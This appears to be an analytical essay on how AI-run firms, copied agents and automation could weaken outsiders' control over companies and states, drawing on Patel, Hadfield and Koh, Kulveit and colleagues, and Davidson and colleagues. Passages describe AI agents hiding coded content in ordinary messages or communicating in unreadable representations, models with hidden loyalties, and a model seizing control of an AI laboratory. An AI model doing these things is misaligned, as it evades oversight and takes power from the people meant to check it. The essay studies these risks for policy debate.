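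In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines Google with a million copies of its best engineers. He is writing about future AI that can do basically anything a human can. He thinks firms would also copy whole teams that had worked well together, but he is "25% sure" that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

Human employees provide a check on managers because any of them might refuse an order or report it. Copies of one AI model share its dispositions, so if one accepts a dubious task, the others probably will too. This could also help outsiders, because if a model refuses to commit fraud, all its copies would refuse. But managers can test models before choosing which one to copy, so they could pick one that complies.

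AI also makes it harder to find a responsible party. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a person in 2030 who lets an AI agent fix a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult an AI system built on another company's model. If one of the copies damages a neighbour's network, it is unclear which agent a court should treat as having acted. A firm might also delete that copy before the case is heard, and the court would then lack its memory of the event.

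Copies of one AI can cause more harm at once than a firm can pay for. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) warns that copied agents may make the same mistakes together, so the mistakes no longer average out. Suppose each of 100 human inspectors has a 5 percent chance per year of making an error that costs neighbours $1 million. Their firm can expect to owe about $5 million a year. If the firm replaces them with 100 AI copies that have the same error rate but all err together, the expected harm is the same, but it comes as a single $100 million loss about once in twenty years. A firm that owns $20 million cannot pay more than that, so its expected bill falls to $1 million a year, and it has much less reason to take care.

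### Pooling what the copies learn

People pass on skills slowly because nobody can copy a memory from one brain to another. A firm with 10,000 copies of an AI salesperson could collect the day's records from all of them, train a central model on those records overnight, and start the next morning with 10,000 copies that have each learned from all the records. Patel compares this to Tesla's driving software, which can learn from the records of millions of drivers.

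He expects something closer to merging to come later. A central AI would keep sending out specialized copies and absorbing what they learned, either through summaries or through direct changes to its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The boundaries between copies would then start to blur.

Even the simpler kind of pooling could weaken competition. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which AI agents generate training data as they work, and then improve by training on it. Human managers pass on experience too, but AI agents can keep improving with more data after a person would have stopped, and the firm can give each improvement to every agent. If costs keep falling as output grows, the largest firm gains an advantage over its rivals, and unhappy customers may eventually have no rival to turn to.

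Pooling also widens the knowledge gap between a firm and its owners. Patel thinks the AI workers who run the firm would know everything about it, while outside shareholders would still know "roughly nothing". He considers this the big exception to the efficiency of automated firms. A board of directors that depends on managers for its information would have a similar problem.

### Directing thousands of agents without middle managers

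Sloan (2025), in *The cybernetic CEO*, quotes the policy writer Dean Ball on how a chief executive's order loses fidelity at each layer of an ordinary company, because somebody misinterprets it, ignores it or carries it out half-heartedly. Ball expects AI agents to eliminate this problem in many business processes and reduce it in many others. Sloan isn't sure that any of this will work outside companies that sell software to other software companies.

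Patel describes an extreme case in which copies of an AI chief executive would replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers. The copies would plan every product, review every change to the code and answer every customer. He claims that everyone in such a firm would work only for its profits.

In Williamson's model, AI could increase a leader's control by removing layers of the hierarchy or by making each layer pass on the leader's intent more faithfully. The table shows the share of that intent that reaches the bottom.

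| Layers below the top | 90% fidelity per layer | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 81% | 90% | 98% |
| Six | 53% | 74% | 94% |

Removing four of the six layers raises the total from 53 to 81 percent, but keeping all six and raising fidelity to 99 percent raises it even more. In a human firm, the two methods partly conflict. With fewer layers, each manager supervises more people and has less time for each, so fidelity tends to fall. Copies of the leader could avoid this conflict, because more computing power would give every agent a supervisor who pays it close attention. Contact between agents might also help. *Control loss and Fayol’s gangplanks*, a paper on Williamson's theory, finds that ties between people at the same level can limit control loss, as long as superiors keep their influence over their direct subordinates.

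Patel's further prediction of "approximately no miscommunication, ever again" is too strong. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn divide communication into formulating, sending, receiving and remembering a message. Software can send and store a message exactly, but a leader can still word it badly and an agent can still misread it. Hadfield and Koh add that the people who design an AI agent cannot fully specify what they want from it, much as two firms cannot write a contract that covers every eventuality. The agent may then pursue something its designers did not intend, so an organization can get rid of lazy employees and still have agents that do not do what its leaders want.

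If the leaders do gain control, insiders' agency costs fall, but outsiders benefit only if the leaders choose to follow the rules. A chief executive who decided to comply with a new safety rule could have every AI agent follow it the same afternoon. Fines would also work better on a firm whose leaders could change its conduct. But a chief executive who decided to cheat, as managers at Volkswagen did, would be obeyed just as quickly, and fewer people might talk to regulators.

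### Work faster than outside review

The Interstate Commerce Act required railways to give the public ten days' notice before raising their rates. In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines a future economy of copied human minds that run up to a thousand times faster than ours. A team working at that speed would experience about 27 years during those ten days.

Software already acts faster than its supervisors can react at some narrow tasks. Hadfield and Koh cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall in share prices that wiped out about $1 trillion in fifteen minutes. Two years later, Knight Capital's order router ran out of control. In both cases, the software did little besides trade. If agents could also sign contracts, hire suppliers and move money, outsiders would have more to undo by the time they reacted.

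A firm can slow its AI agents down by having a person approve the final decision, but this may lead to more errors. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which several decision-makers handle a case in turn, and each may correct an earlier error or add a new one. The best order depends on each decision-maker's chance of correcting an error divided by its chance of adding one. Suppose a human reviewer corrects 50 percent of errors and introduces one 10 percent of the time, which gives a ratio of 5. If an AI reviewer corrects 60 percent and introduces one 5 percent of the time, its ratio is 12, so the AI should go last. Hadfield and Koh also cite a fact-checking experiment in which the best results were close to those from letting the AI decide alone whenever it was confident enough.

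These calculations depend on what counts as an error. A firm will count a lost sale but may not count smoke that drifts over a neighbouring town, so the most efficient order for the firm could be wrong for everyone else. Hadfield and Koh raise this issue but do not resolve it.

In *An Outside View of AI Control*, Hanson calls it a robust pattern that when the world speeds up, those who stay slow face larger risks unless they ally with faster protectors. His reassurance therefore requires somebody on the outsiders' side, probably another AI system, to work at a comparable speed.

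### Messages that outsiders cannot follow

Prosecutors built the Volkswagen case on who had attended which meeting and what they had said. AI agents based on language models mostly write to one another in ordinary text, so an investigator can read their messages if the firm has stored them. Patel expects later agents to exchange latent representations instead, which are the lists of numbers a neural network computes on its way to an answer. Another copy of the same network could use them directly, but a judge would see only numbers. Patel also considers that firms might keep using messages made of separate symbols, because having to compress a thought can improve it, but those symbols would not have to belong to a human language.

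Readable text may also contain hidden information. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents might be able to cheat in ways that humans cannot detect. For instance, an ordinary-looking message could contain a code. There may also be too many messages for an inspector to read, even if each one is understandable. If 10,000 agents each send 100 messages a day, and a reviewer reads one every ten seconds for eight hours, the firm needs about 350 reviewers to read them all.

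Unreadable messages hamper criminal law and regulation most, because both need evidence of what happened inside the firm. But the firm's managers cannot read the messages either, and they have reasons to want a readable record, such as finding out why an agent lost a large customer. This supports Hanson's view that insiders will try to keep control. The argument fails if unreadable messages are so much cheaper or faster that firms that insist on text lose business to firms that don't.

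### What exists in 2026

Software developers already build groups of AI agents that divide up work. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which an "orchestrator" agent receives a request and assigns parts of it to other agents that plan, look things up or check the results. Other designs have no boss. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes one, built and tested by a Harvard-led group, in which agents collaborate through something like a market. Williamson's model fits such a system poorly because no single leader's order passes down through layers, and a court looking for whoever gave the order might not find anyone.

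| Mechanism | What exists | What is still conjecture | Restraints it affects most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Many copies of one model at work at once | Copies that can replace nearly any employee | Employees, liability |
| Pooling | Central training on records from many users or machines | Merging the separate experience of copies into one mind | Competition, boards |
| Flattened hierarchy | Agents that assign work to other agents | A large firm run by copies of its leader | Employees |
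| Machine speed | Automated trading and other software that acts before people can review it | A whole firm that runs hundreds of times faster than its regulators | Regulation, courts, boards |
| Unreadable messages | Research on models that reason in internal numbers instead of words | Firms that run mainly on messages no person can read | Criminal law, regulation |

The existing versions can already affect outside control in particular cases, as they did for Knight's shareholders. Most of the larger claims about whole firms depend on items in the column of conjectures, especially AI that can do almost any job.

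### How large would such firms grow?

In 1933 the economist Frank Knight observed that the prospect of monopoly profits gives a firm a strong reason to keep expanding. Economists have since offered several explanations for why firms stop expanding, including Williamson's control loss and Jensen and Meckling's agency costs. Hadfield and Koh argue that these obstacles seem intrinsic to humans. People communicate slowly, know more than they can put into words, and mostly dislike work. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and designers can try to build them without a wish to shirk.

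If coordination costs fall, firm sizes may change abruptly. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which firms can merge and combine their abilities, or split and divide them. As the cost of organizing falls in the model, the economy suddenly moves from many specialized firms to a few large ones that each operate in many industries. A regulator watching for a gradual trend in firm sizes might therefore get little warning, so a long delay in responding would do more harm.

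Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, similarly argue that AI can make it efficient to move control to the centre. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is scattered among many people. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it but cannot easily write it down. For example, a café manager may know which regulars will accept a price rise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI can turn such local knowledge into something headquarters can own, and can help headquarters process much more of it.

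Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge could move in the opposite direction. A restaurant chain's headquarters has its own tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, and AI could give this to a local owner, who would then no longer need the chain. AI may also let one person do the work of a department. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task. If AI spreads as quickly as the internet and mobile phones did, many people will have these abilities at once.

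Either outcome would change how much control outsiders have. A giant firm is easy to find and has assets to pay damages, but its customers have few alternatives and it may have great political influence. A one-person firm faces plenty of rivals, but it may own little besides a subscription to another company's AI model, so it can cause more harm than it can pay for. Goldfarb warns that decentralization would also give more people dangerous tools, such as the means for cyberattacks.

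Patel himself doubts that one firm will take over the economy. He borrows the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide. A firm that grows too large may optimize for goals that no longer match what its customers want. It could then waste a lot of money and still be hard to replace.

### Copied human minds

Several of these mechanisms appeared earlier in writing about whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technology that would scan a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. The idea is useful here because an emulation would have human skills and motives, which economists understand better than those of an unfamiliar AI, but people could copy it like a file.

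Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of copied brain emulations whose members accept deletion for the sake of the group's aims. A superorganism's owners or members could save an emulation when it is rested and fully prepared, copy it for one short job, delete the copy afterwards, and start again from the saved state. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape. Willing copies would get more work out of the same computers and could outbid unwilling ones for computing power.

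An organization could use the same procedure to make its staff loyal. It could put copies through staged situations, inspect their software, and keep only a version it trusted. Because experience might later change a copy's values, the organization would replace it with a fresh one before that happened. Shulman thinks a government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with copies who all think alike, perhaps with one such official for every other resident. Governments have always depended on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government of copies would not. He adds that such a government could use its power to protect a liberal constitution or to make a tyranny permanent, and that teams of copies from rival states could jointly enforce a treaty.

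Hanson accepts much of this picture. In *The Age of Em*, emulated workers, or "ems", reproduce as exact copies, firms usually copy whole teams together, and most copies exist only for one short task. Copies of the same person form clans. But in *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman, Hanson denies that this leads to groups large enough to dominate a civilization. He points out that both biological species and human organizations achieve strong loyalty on small scales but much less on large ones. Agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. Most of the gains Shulman expects from shared values are also available through property, contracts and trade, since an em could agree to the terms of its life, including when it ends, before anybody creates it. Hanson also expects em societies to be wary of clans whose members cooperate too closely with each other, much as industrial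 societies moved away from strong family clans.

His best objection is that copies assigned to different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than the specialist. An organization that keeps resetting its workers therefore keeps them loyal but loses their experience, while one that lets them learn risks letting their values drift apart. Effective merging would remove this trade-off, so Shulman's superorganisms depend heavily on merging, the most speculative part of Patel's firm. With language models, though, resetting workers to keep them loyal is already easy. Users can start a fresh session from the same saved model whenever they like, and the model doesn't have to be willing to die.

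### Why organizations might stay familiar

Conway's law is the observation that a program's structure tends to mirror that of the organization that made it. A company with separate teams for payments and deliveries, for example, will probably write separate payment and delivery modules. In *An Outside View of AI Control*, Hanson infers from this that software can usually tolerate many different structures, while organizations have a stronger need to keep their familiar lines of communication and authority. A world in which software does most jobs could therefore still have recognizable jobs, divisions, firms, professions and nations, to which outsiders could apply the restraints they use today.

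Some current AI systems copy the structure of human organizations. Xian and colleagues report that some medical AI systems divide work among agents that mimic hospital specialties, while others give each agent a few steps in a workflow. Developers also have a reason to copy human structures, since their customers are human organizations. However, Conway's law, that software mirrors the communication structure of the organization that builds it, describes software made by people, who find it easier to talk within a team than between teams. Agents that exchange information almost instantly might write software, and design organizations, without the same boundaries.

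Hanson also thinks that most advanced software will do narrow tasks, where the main dangers are bad work and hostile takeover. He sees the risk from very capable software with the wrong goals as concentrated in broad tasks such as investment, management, law and governance. That would leave fewer systems to worry about, but it doesn't resolve much of the concern about new internal structures, because organizations that flatten their hierarchies give management to AI.

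Some limits on an organization's size have little to do with human weakness. As agents are added, the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents have 45 possible pairs, and a thousand have 499,500. Xian and colleagues warn that miscoordination can outweigh the benefits of specialization. They also find that agents do not stay consistently in their assigned roles over long exchanges, and that groups of agents are easier to manipulate than single models because one defective component can affect the rest. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn argue from a simulation that every hierarchy eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment, because small distortions accumulate until those at the top can no longer diagnose what is wrong. They extend the claim to organizations without a hierarchy. An AI firm would escape this only if its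 messages lost nothing in wording or interpretation.

Hanson expects such failures to result mostly in waste. Larger organizations have higher agency costs, he argues, but their users can still get what they want by paying somewhat more. Advanced software will also have many parts, some of which will try to keep the others under control. Rivalry between copies could give outsiders a kind of internal check, as disgruntled employees do now.

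An earlier version of Hadfield and Koh's chapter describes a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines tend to copy themselves faster than the rest, and buyers cannot always tell them apart from machines that work properly. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over production and human consumption falls to zero. This happens even though the machines do not conspire or share any values, and neither their owners nor their customers can stop them through the market.

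## What leverage do outsiders keep when an organization needs few people?

In Ely and Szentes's model, machines crowd out human consumption without any intent to harm people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that people could lose most of their influence over real economies and states, even if no AI ever tries to seize power and every AI does the job its owners gave it. On this view, organizations treat people tolerably well largely because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.

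### Control that comes from being needed

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies and states serve human wants fairly well, though nothing guarantees it. They add that people influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also simply by working in them.

A bus company in a small city might need two hundred drivers every morning. Passengers can complain about the company, and voters can replace the council that oversees it, but the drivers can also refuse to work. They won't accept a wage they can't live on, and most would refuse to drive a bus with bad brakes past their own children's school. If software drives the buses, passengers can still complain and vote, but the company no longer depends on drivers who can refuse.

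Kulveit and colleagues illustrate how much economies depend on people by noting that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and that about 60 percent of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. But firms that need people don't necessarily treat them well. Being needed gives people leverage only if they are free to withhold their work. American cotton planters depended on the people they enslaved, who did not have that freedom.

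The paper draws on Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that states' reliance on their citizens did much to make governments more responsive. A state that wants skilled workers and a motivated army has reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think such investments helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations. Tax collection also depends mostly on people paying without resisting. Governments recruit their soldiers and police from the population, too. If they mistreat that population too badly, the soldiers may refuse orders or let someone else overthrow the government.

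### The comparison with oil states

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its citizens. The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy introduced the idea in 1970, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2008). Kulveit and colleagues use these states as their main example of a government that needs its people less. Citizens who pay no tax engage less in politics, and the government can spend its oil money on keeping the army and the elite loyal. The Intelligence Curse, an essay series, extends the comparison to both states and companies that would not need to rely on people for revenue if they earned most of it from AI.

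Suppose a government collects $900 billion a year from taxes on wages and $100 billion from taxes on AI companies. A policy that drives away a tenth of the workforce costs it about $90 billion a year. If wage taxes instead raised $100 billion and AI companies paid $900 billion, the same policy would cost about $10 billion, and the finance minister would have much less reason to object.

Kuwait does not fit the theory well. The Carnegie Endowment observed that the country should have become more autocratic as its dependence on oil rose, but that it did not. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and still is. Oil money may do more to keep autocracies in place than to destroy working institutions in established democracies.

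Even the richest oil state has to employ human soldiers, police officers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace many of them, so an AI-funded state could depend less on its people than any oil state has. However, a government can leave oil in the ground for ten years and still have it, while a lead in AI may disappear within months unless somebody keeps spending to maintain it. A state that lived on AI profits would therefore have less freedom than an oil state to ignore its rivals, though not necessarily its citizens.

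### Why organizations might all drift the same way

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would push firms and governments to replace people even if nobody wanted the overall result. A firm that has people check every AI decision will lose business to one that doesn't. A country that relies on human soldiers and planners may fear falling behind one that relies on machines. Employers must also follow minimum wage laws, follow safety rules and pay payroll taxes for human workers, but mostly not for AI systems. And people who expect AI to take over a profession are less likely to train for it, which leaves employers with fewer qualified people and another reason to automate.

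The next premise is that AI will serve bad incentives as efficiently as good ones. A lender that profits from confusing its customers could use AI to confuse each of them individually. Such harm can also spread from one part of society to another. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence government policy and public attitudes.

They distinguish two stages of the final outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may live well but have less and less say in decisions. Suppose ordinary households own 60 percent of a country's wealth, and their wealth grows by 5 percent a year while total wealth grows by 30 percent. After ten years the households are 63 percent richer, but total wealth is almost 14 times what it was, so their share has fallen to about 7 percent (60 percent × 1.63 ÷ 13.8). In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford necessities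 because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would leave citizens dependent on the state for their living when the state no longer depended on them for revenue. The payments might still continue for a long time, since governments today pay pensioners whose labour they do not need. But pensioners vote alongside millions of workers, most of whom expect to become pensioners themselves.

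The early premises have some historical support, but the later ones are forecasts that require AI able to replace people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a similar scenario in which owners and workers stop depending on each other. He thinks elites would then have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a universal basic income. But he calls this a tail risk, which seems fairer than calling it a prediction.

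### Seizing power without supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines deliberate seizures of power, which the gradual argument does not require. It argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a state, including an established democracy. Today even a dictator needs thousands of soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to help.

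Such refusals have mattered before. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy refused President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The next official in line fired the prosecutor, but the refusals alerted the public at once that something was wrong.

A leader who needs fewer people also has fewer people to keep quiet. Suppose an illegal plan requires 100 people, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87 percent. If AI agents do most of the work and only five people know about the plan, the chance falls to about 10 percent. These figures are only illustrative, since real colleagues influence one another, but a plan that requires many people gives outsiders a good deal of protection even when nearly all of those people would stay silent.

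Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which AI could raise the risk of a coup:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. In one of the paper's scenarios, an army hurries to deploy robots that follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody has settled which should prevail when the two conflict.
- Somebody could build hidden loyalties into an AI system, so that it appeared to serve an institution while working for someone else. In April 2025, when the paper came out, models trained to deceive did so in basic ways that were easy to discover. Detection could become harder if AI takes over the work of developing AI and no engineer is left to notice the change.
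- A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves. They might then outmatch the courts, legislators and auditors who are supposed to check them.

All three depend on AI much more capable than the systems of early 2025, and the first two also require governments or armies to deploy it widely. Davidson and colleagues believe precautions could make the risk very low. They recommend, for example, that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers and that no single person command enough of it to stage a coup.

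### AI laboratories that need fewer researchers

AI companies may be the first large organizations to replace their most important staff with AI. Their employees have unusual power because they can all leave. In November 2023, many OpenAI employees publicly sided with the chief executive, Sam Altman, in his conflict with the board, and helped him win. The board's job was to oversee management, so employees' leverage doesn't always help outsiders control a company.

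OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern" and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern handles well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction, and people still set the priorities. If an agent's workday is counted like a person's, the company's figures suggest that AI agents supplied more than three quarters of OpenAI's research time by September, up from about half in June. The two workdays are not really equivalent, so this does not show that staff have lost three quarters of their influence.

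In the debate about these laboratories, a "machine organization" is a company in which AI has replaced the employees who matter most to how it runs, though it could still employ technicians to look after its computers. Ride-hailing shows how this can happen step by step. A taxi firm once had a human dispatcher who told human drivers where to go. Uber replaced the dispatcher with software that directs the drivers, and robotaxis then replace the drivers too.

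An AI laboratory could become a machine organization in several ways. A model could seize control of the company against the wishes of its people. The board could openly appoint a model as chief executive. Or staff could hand over control without deciding to. In that case, the chief executive would keep the title and attend important meetings, but a model would write the correspondence and plan strategy, and employees would approve its proposals without seriously checking them.

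Outsiders would probably find this last path the hardest to notice. Customers would get the same service, suppliers would get paid, and the names on the website would stay the same. Even a regulator who interviewed the chief executive might hear sensible answers that a model had prepared. This path could result from ordinary behavior, as busy people accept advice that is usually good. All of these paths are hypothetical, and no large AI company is known to have completed any of them.

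### Cowen's reply: checks and balances

In *Gradual Empowerment?*, the economist Tyler Cowen calls the argument of Kulveit and colleagues one of the smarter ones he has seen, but says he is "very far from convinced". He asks when humans were ever in control. He also expects AI to be fairly decentralized, with many human owners, because people were already copying the Chinese company DeepSeek's model for very small sums.

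Cowen argues mainly that there is no reason to expect enough AIs to collude against humans. With or without AI, a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a whole society that unites against them, but societies rarely do this to anyone except extreme criminals. Cowen also doubts that American and Chinese AIs would cooperate much with each other. He therefore considers "checks and balances forever" much more likely.

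Rivalry between AI systems is a good argument against the scenario in which AIs form a single bloc. It would also make coups harder, because a plotter would have to defeat systems that belong to other people. But Kulveit and colleagues say their scenario requires no coordinated grab for power. For example, if a thousand landlords each discover that a data centre pays more rent than a family, the families lose their homes even though the landlords never coordinated.

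Competition protects people who have something to offer. A worker can leave a cruel boss if another employer wants her labour, but having many employers does not help her if none of them want it. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit similarly complains that people expect the state to rescue the economy, or culture to rescue the state, and overlook that all three would need humans less at the same time.

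Outsiders have had some control over individual organizations. In the Volkswagen case, people who breathe exhaust fumes were able to get a carmaker punished, though slowly and imperfectly. Cowen doubts that humans were ever in control, which is fair about civilization as a whole, since nobody chose the industrial revolution, but control over one organization is a smaller thing.

### Hanson's reply: shared law and property

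Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) compares life among very capable robots to retiring abroad. A retiree with few skills to sell needs the locals to respect her property, but they don't have to share her values. Hanson argues that if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they used with humans, people could live comfortably off their savings in a very rich world. His later *Chalmers Reply #2* again advises that machines and humans use the same or similar institutions to keep the peace.

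Others have developed this into a case for giving AIs legal rights. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs with property would have something to lose in a rebellion, because if taking property became normal, theirs could be taken next. The law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes letting AIs make contracts, own things and sue for harm, as companies can, so that humans and AIs both gain more from trade than from conflict.

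The argument's weak point is its assumption that AIs could not respect each other's property while ignoring ours. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, notes that a farmer's neighbours do not conclude he is a thief when he takes eggs from his hens. AIs might also be able to check each other's honesty by inspecting each other's minds, and so would not need to judge each other by how they treat humans. European settlers in North America enforced property law among themselves while taking land from indigenous nations, and few seem to have worried that their own farms would be taken next.

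Hanson's reply is most convincing if humans and AIs share a property system so closely that nobody can easily exclude the humans. If a pensioner and an AI-run company both own shares in the same fund, a rule that cancels the pensioner's shares makes the company's less secure too. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), Assadi accepts a similar picture, in which AIs would first spend a few decades working alongside people under human property law, and only later do nearly all the work while humans lived off land or company shares. A much faster transition might leave too little time for the affairs of humans and AIs to become so entangled.

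The reply also leaves out anyone who arrives with no savings. A retiree abroad may have a safe bank account but no vote. So even if Hanson is right, people could be secure and still have little control over the organizations around them. He would probably accept that, since he doubts that it is worth trying to control future generations.

### Owning the machines

If people own the AI companies, they receive the profits and spend them. Firms would still have to please human customers, and wages would matter less. This directly addresses the economic part of the gradual argument. It also weakens the oil comparison, because ownership could be spread across many households rather than held by a government.

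But ownership has often failed to bring control, as Insull's shareholders discovered. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, though he does not decide how to spend it. Kings resisted losing that power, as the execution of Charles I shows, so owners of AI companies may also fight to keep theirs, though small shareholders have fewer means to do so.

Owners can also lose power. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position but gave way to entrepreneurs. Savings are also riskier when they are someone's only source of income. A nurse who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but a person who lives entirely off shares has no other income. People who live on capital therefore depend more on courts to enforce their claims.

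Almost everyone would lose if a tiny group took control, including many members of today's elites, but they might still fail to stop it. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, gives three reasons in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. Events could move too fast, people might not notice in time, and some of those best placed to resist might be making too much money from their investments to want to.

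### AI staff that refuse

If developers train AI agents to refuse illegal orders, managers who replace their staff with AI could still face refusals. AI agents might even be a better check on managers than human staff, because they have no families to threaten. Davidson and colleagues expect considerable pressure to make AI in governments and armies follow the law.

Outsiders may still have reason to worry even if AIs are trained to refuse a leader's illegitimate orders. Leaders have a legitimate claim to be obeyed most of the time, which makes the exceptions hard to specify. In a constitutional crisis, for example, the courts and the president may disagree about what the law is. An AI may also know less than a soldier about what is going on. A soldier ordered to arrest legislators can phone a cousin in the capital and ask what has happened, while an AI may have to rely on what its operators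 tell it. A leader who controls the training could also remove the refusals or hide an exception to them.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI to hand that power over, and will have few humans left to control the AI. This gives cautious leaders a selfish reason to keep human staff, but many leaders in history have not been cautious.

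Law-abiding AI therefore directly answers the coup argument, provided outsiders can verify that the models refuse illegal orders. It does much less to prevent gradual disempowerment, because a government that stops listening to its citizens may never give an illegal order, and a bank that replaces its staff and closes its rural branches is probably acting legally.

### What early evidence would look like

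Kulveit and colleagues propose several measurements, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI spends without supervision, and how well democratic procedures still influence outcomes. They report no results for these measurements. Some baselines exist for related signs, but each sign could have an innocent cause.

| Possible early sign | Innocent explanation | What exists to compare with |
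|---|---|---|
| An organization keeps its powers but employs far fewer people | Ordinary efficiency | OpenAI's counts of agent workdays; labour's share of American GDP, about 60 percent for over a century |
| Employees report less wrongdoing | Less wrongdoing | Dyck and colleagues' finding that employees revealed 19 percent of exposed frauds from 1996 to 2004 |
| Governments respond less to voters, or firms to shareholders | Voters or shareholders disagree among themselves | Kulveit and colleagues' proposed political measures, without results |

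National averages could hide a loss of leverage. If a country replaced half its police officers with machines, labour's share of GDP might barely change, but the government would need only half as many people to agree to break up a protest. Staff numbers in the police, the army and the tax office therefore deserve more attention than their share of the economy suggests.

A fall in employees' share of the frauds that come to light would be more informative than a fall in the number of employees who report fraud, which would be ambiguous. If journalists and regulators kept finding as many frauds as before but employees' share fell to 5 percent, the likely reason would be that fewer employees were there to see fraud.

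Regular elections would not by themselves show that voters still have influence. Hadshar describes a future United States that still holds elections, but in which parties use biased AI systems to choose the candidates. The candidates compete to offer better state handouts, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy. A better test would compare similar public agencies before and after some of them automate work and cut staff. If voters replaced a council over its housing policy, for example, researchers could measure how quickly and how much each housing office changed its practices. Slower or weaker changes at the automated offices would support Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Faster changes would suggest that human staff had been blocking voters as well as protecting them.

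## Can a company legally run with no human in charge?

A bank that replaced its entire staff with software would still need human directors, because American corporation statutes require directors to be natural persons. The rules are looser for a limited liability company (LLC), a form popular with small firms. An LLC may have another company as its manager, and its owners can write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. Lawyers who think an AI could already run a company by itself therefore usually base their arguments on LLC law.

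### Companies without members

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described a way for a company to legally run with no human in charge. Someone forms an LLC as its only member and signs an operating agreement that binds the company to do whatever a particular program decides. The founder moves some money into the company and resigns. The company can still own property, make contracts and sue, and the program decides how it uses those powers without becoming a legal person itself.

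Many LLC statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, such as 90 days, but Bayern argued that under some of these statutes the operating agreement can override the rule. Two companies could also own each other, so that each always had a member. Critics doubted that judges would read laws written for human businesses so literally, and nobody seems to have tested the method in court.

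Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), accepted that such companies were possible and worried about who would want one. He expected them to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to imprison helps most. He also doubted that any one government could get rid of them, because states and countries compete for the fees companies pay, and a company can move its registration elsewhere.

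Daniel Gervais and John Nay took up the legal argument in a 2023 essay in *Science*. Nay founded Norm Ai, a company that encodes law and regulation into AI systems. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) cites the essay's claim that several states have no law clearly forbidding an AI agent from running a company by itself. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, has also said that an AI probably could not start an LLC under present rules, according to Government Technology. Both claims can be true because in Bayern's method a human starts the company and then leaves.

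For someone harmed by such a company, whether the company is legally valid matters less than whether there is anyone to sue. A judge who refused to recognize a company without members would still have to find someone else to hold responsible, and the founder might have left years earlier.

### A lawsuit against a DAO

Courts have already faced a version of this problem without AI, in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), where holders of digital tokens vote and software carries out the result. Mentat's *The human-optional corporation* notes that Wyoming recognizes DAOs as LLCs and the Marshall Islands also gives them legal standing, but that these arrangements still assume a human somewhere in the chain. Registration gives members limited liability, but if a DAO never registers, it is unclear who is legally responsible for it.

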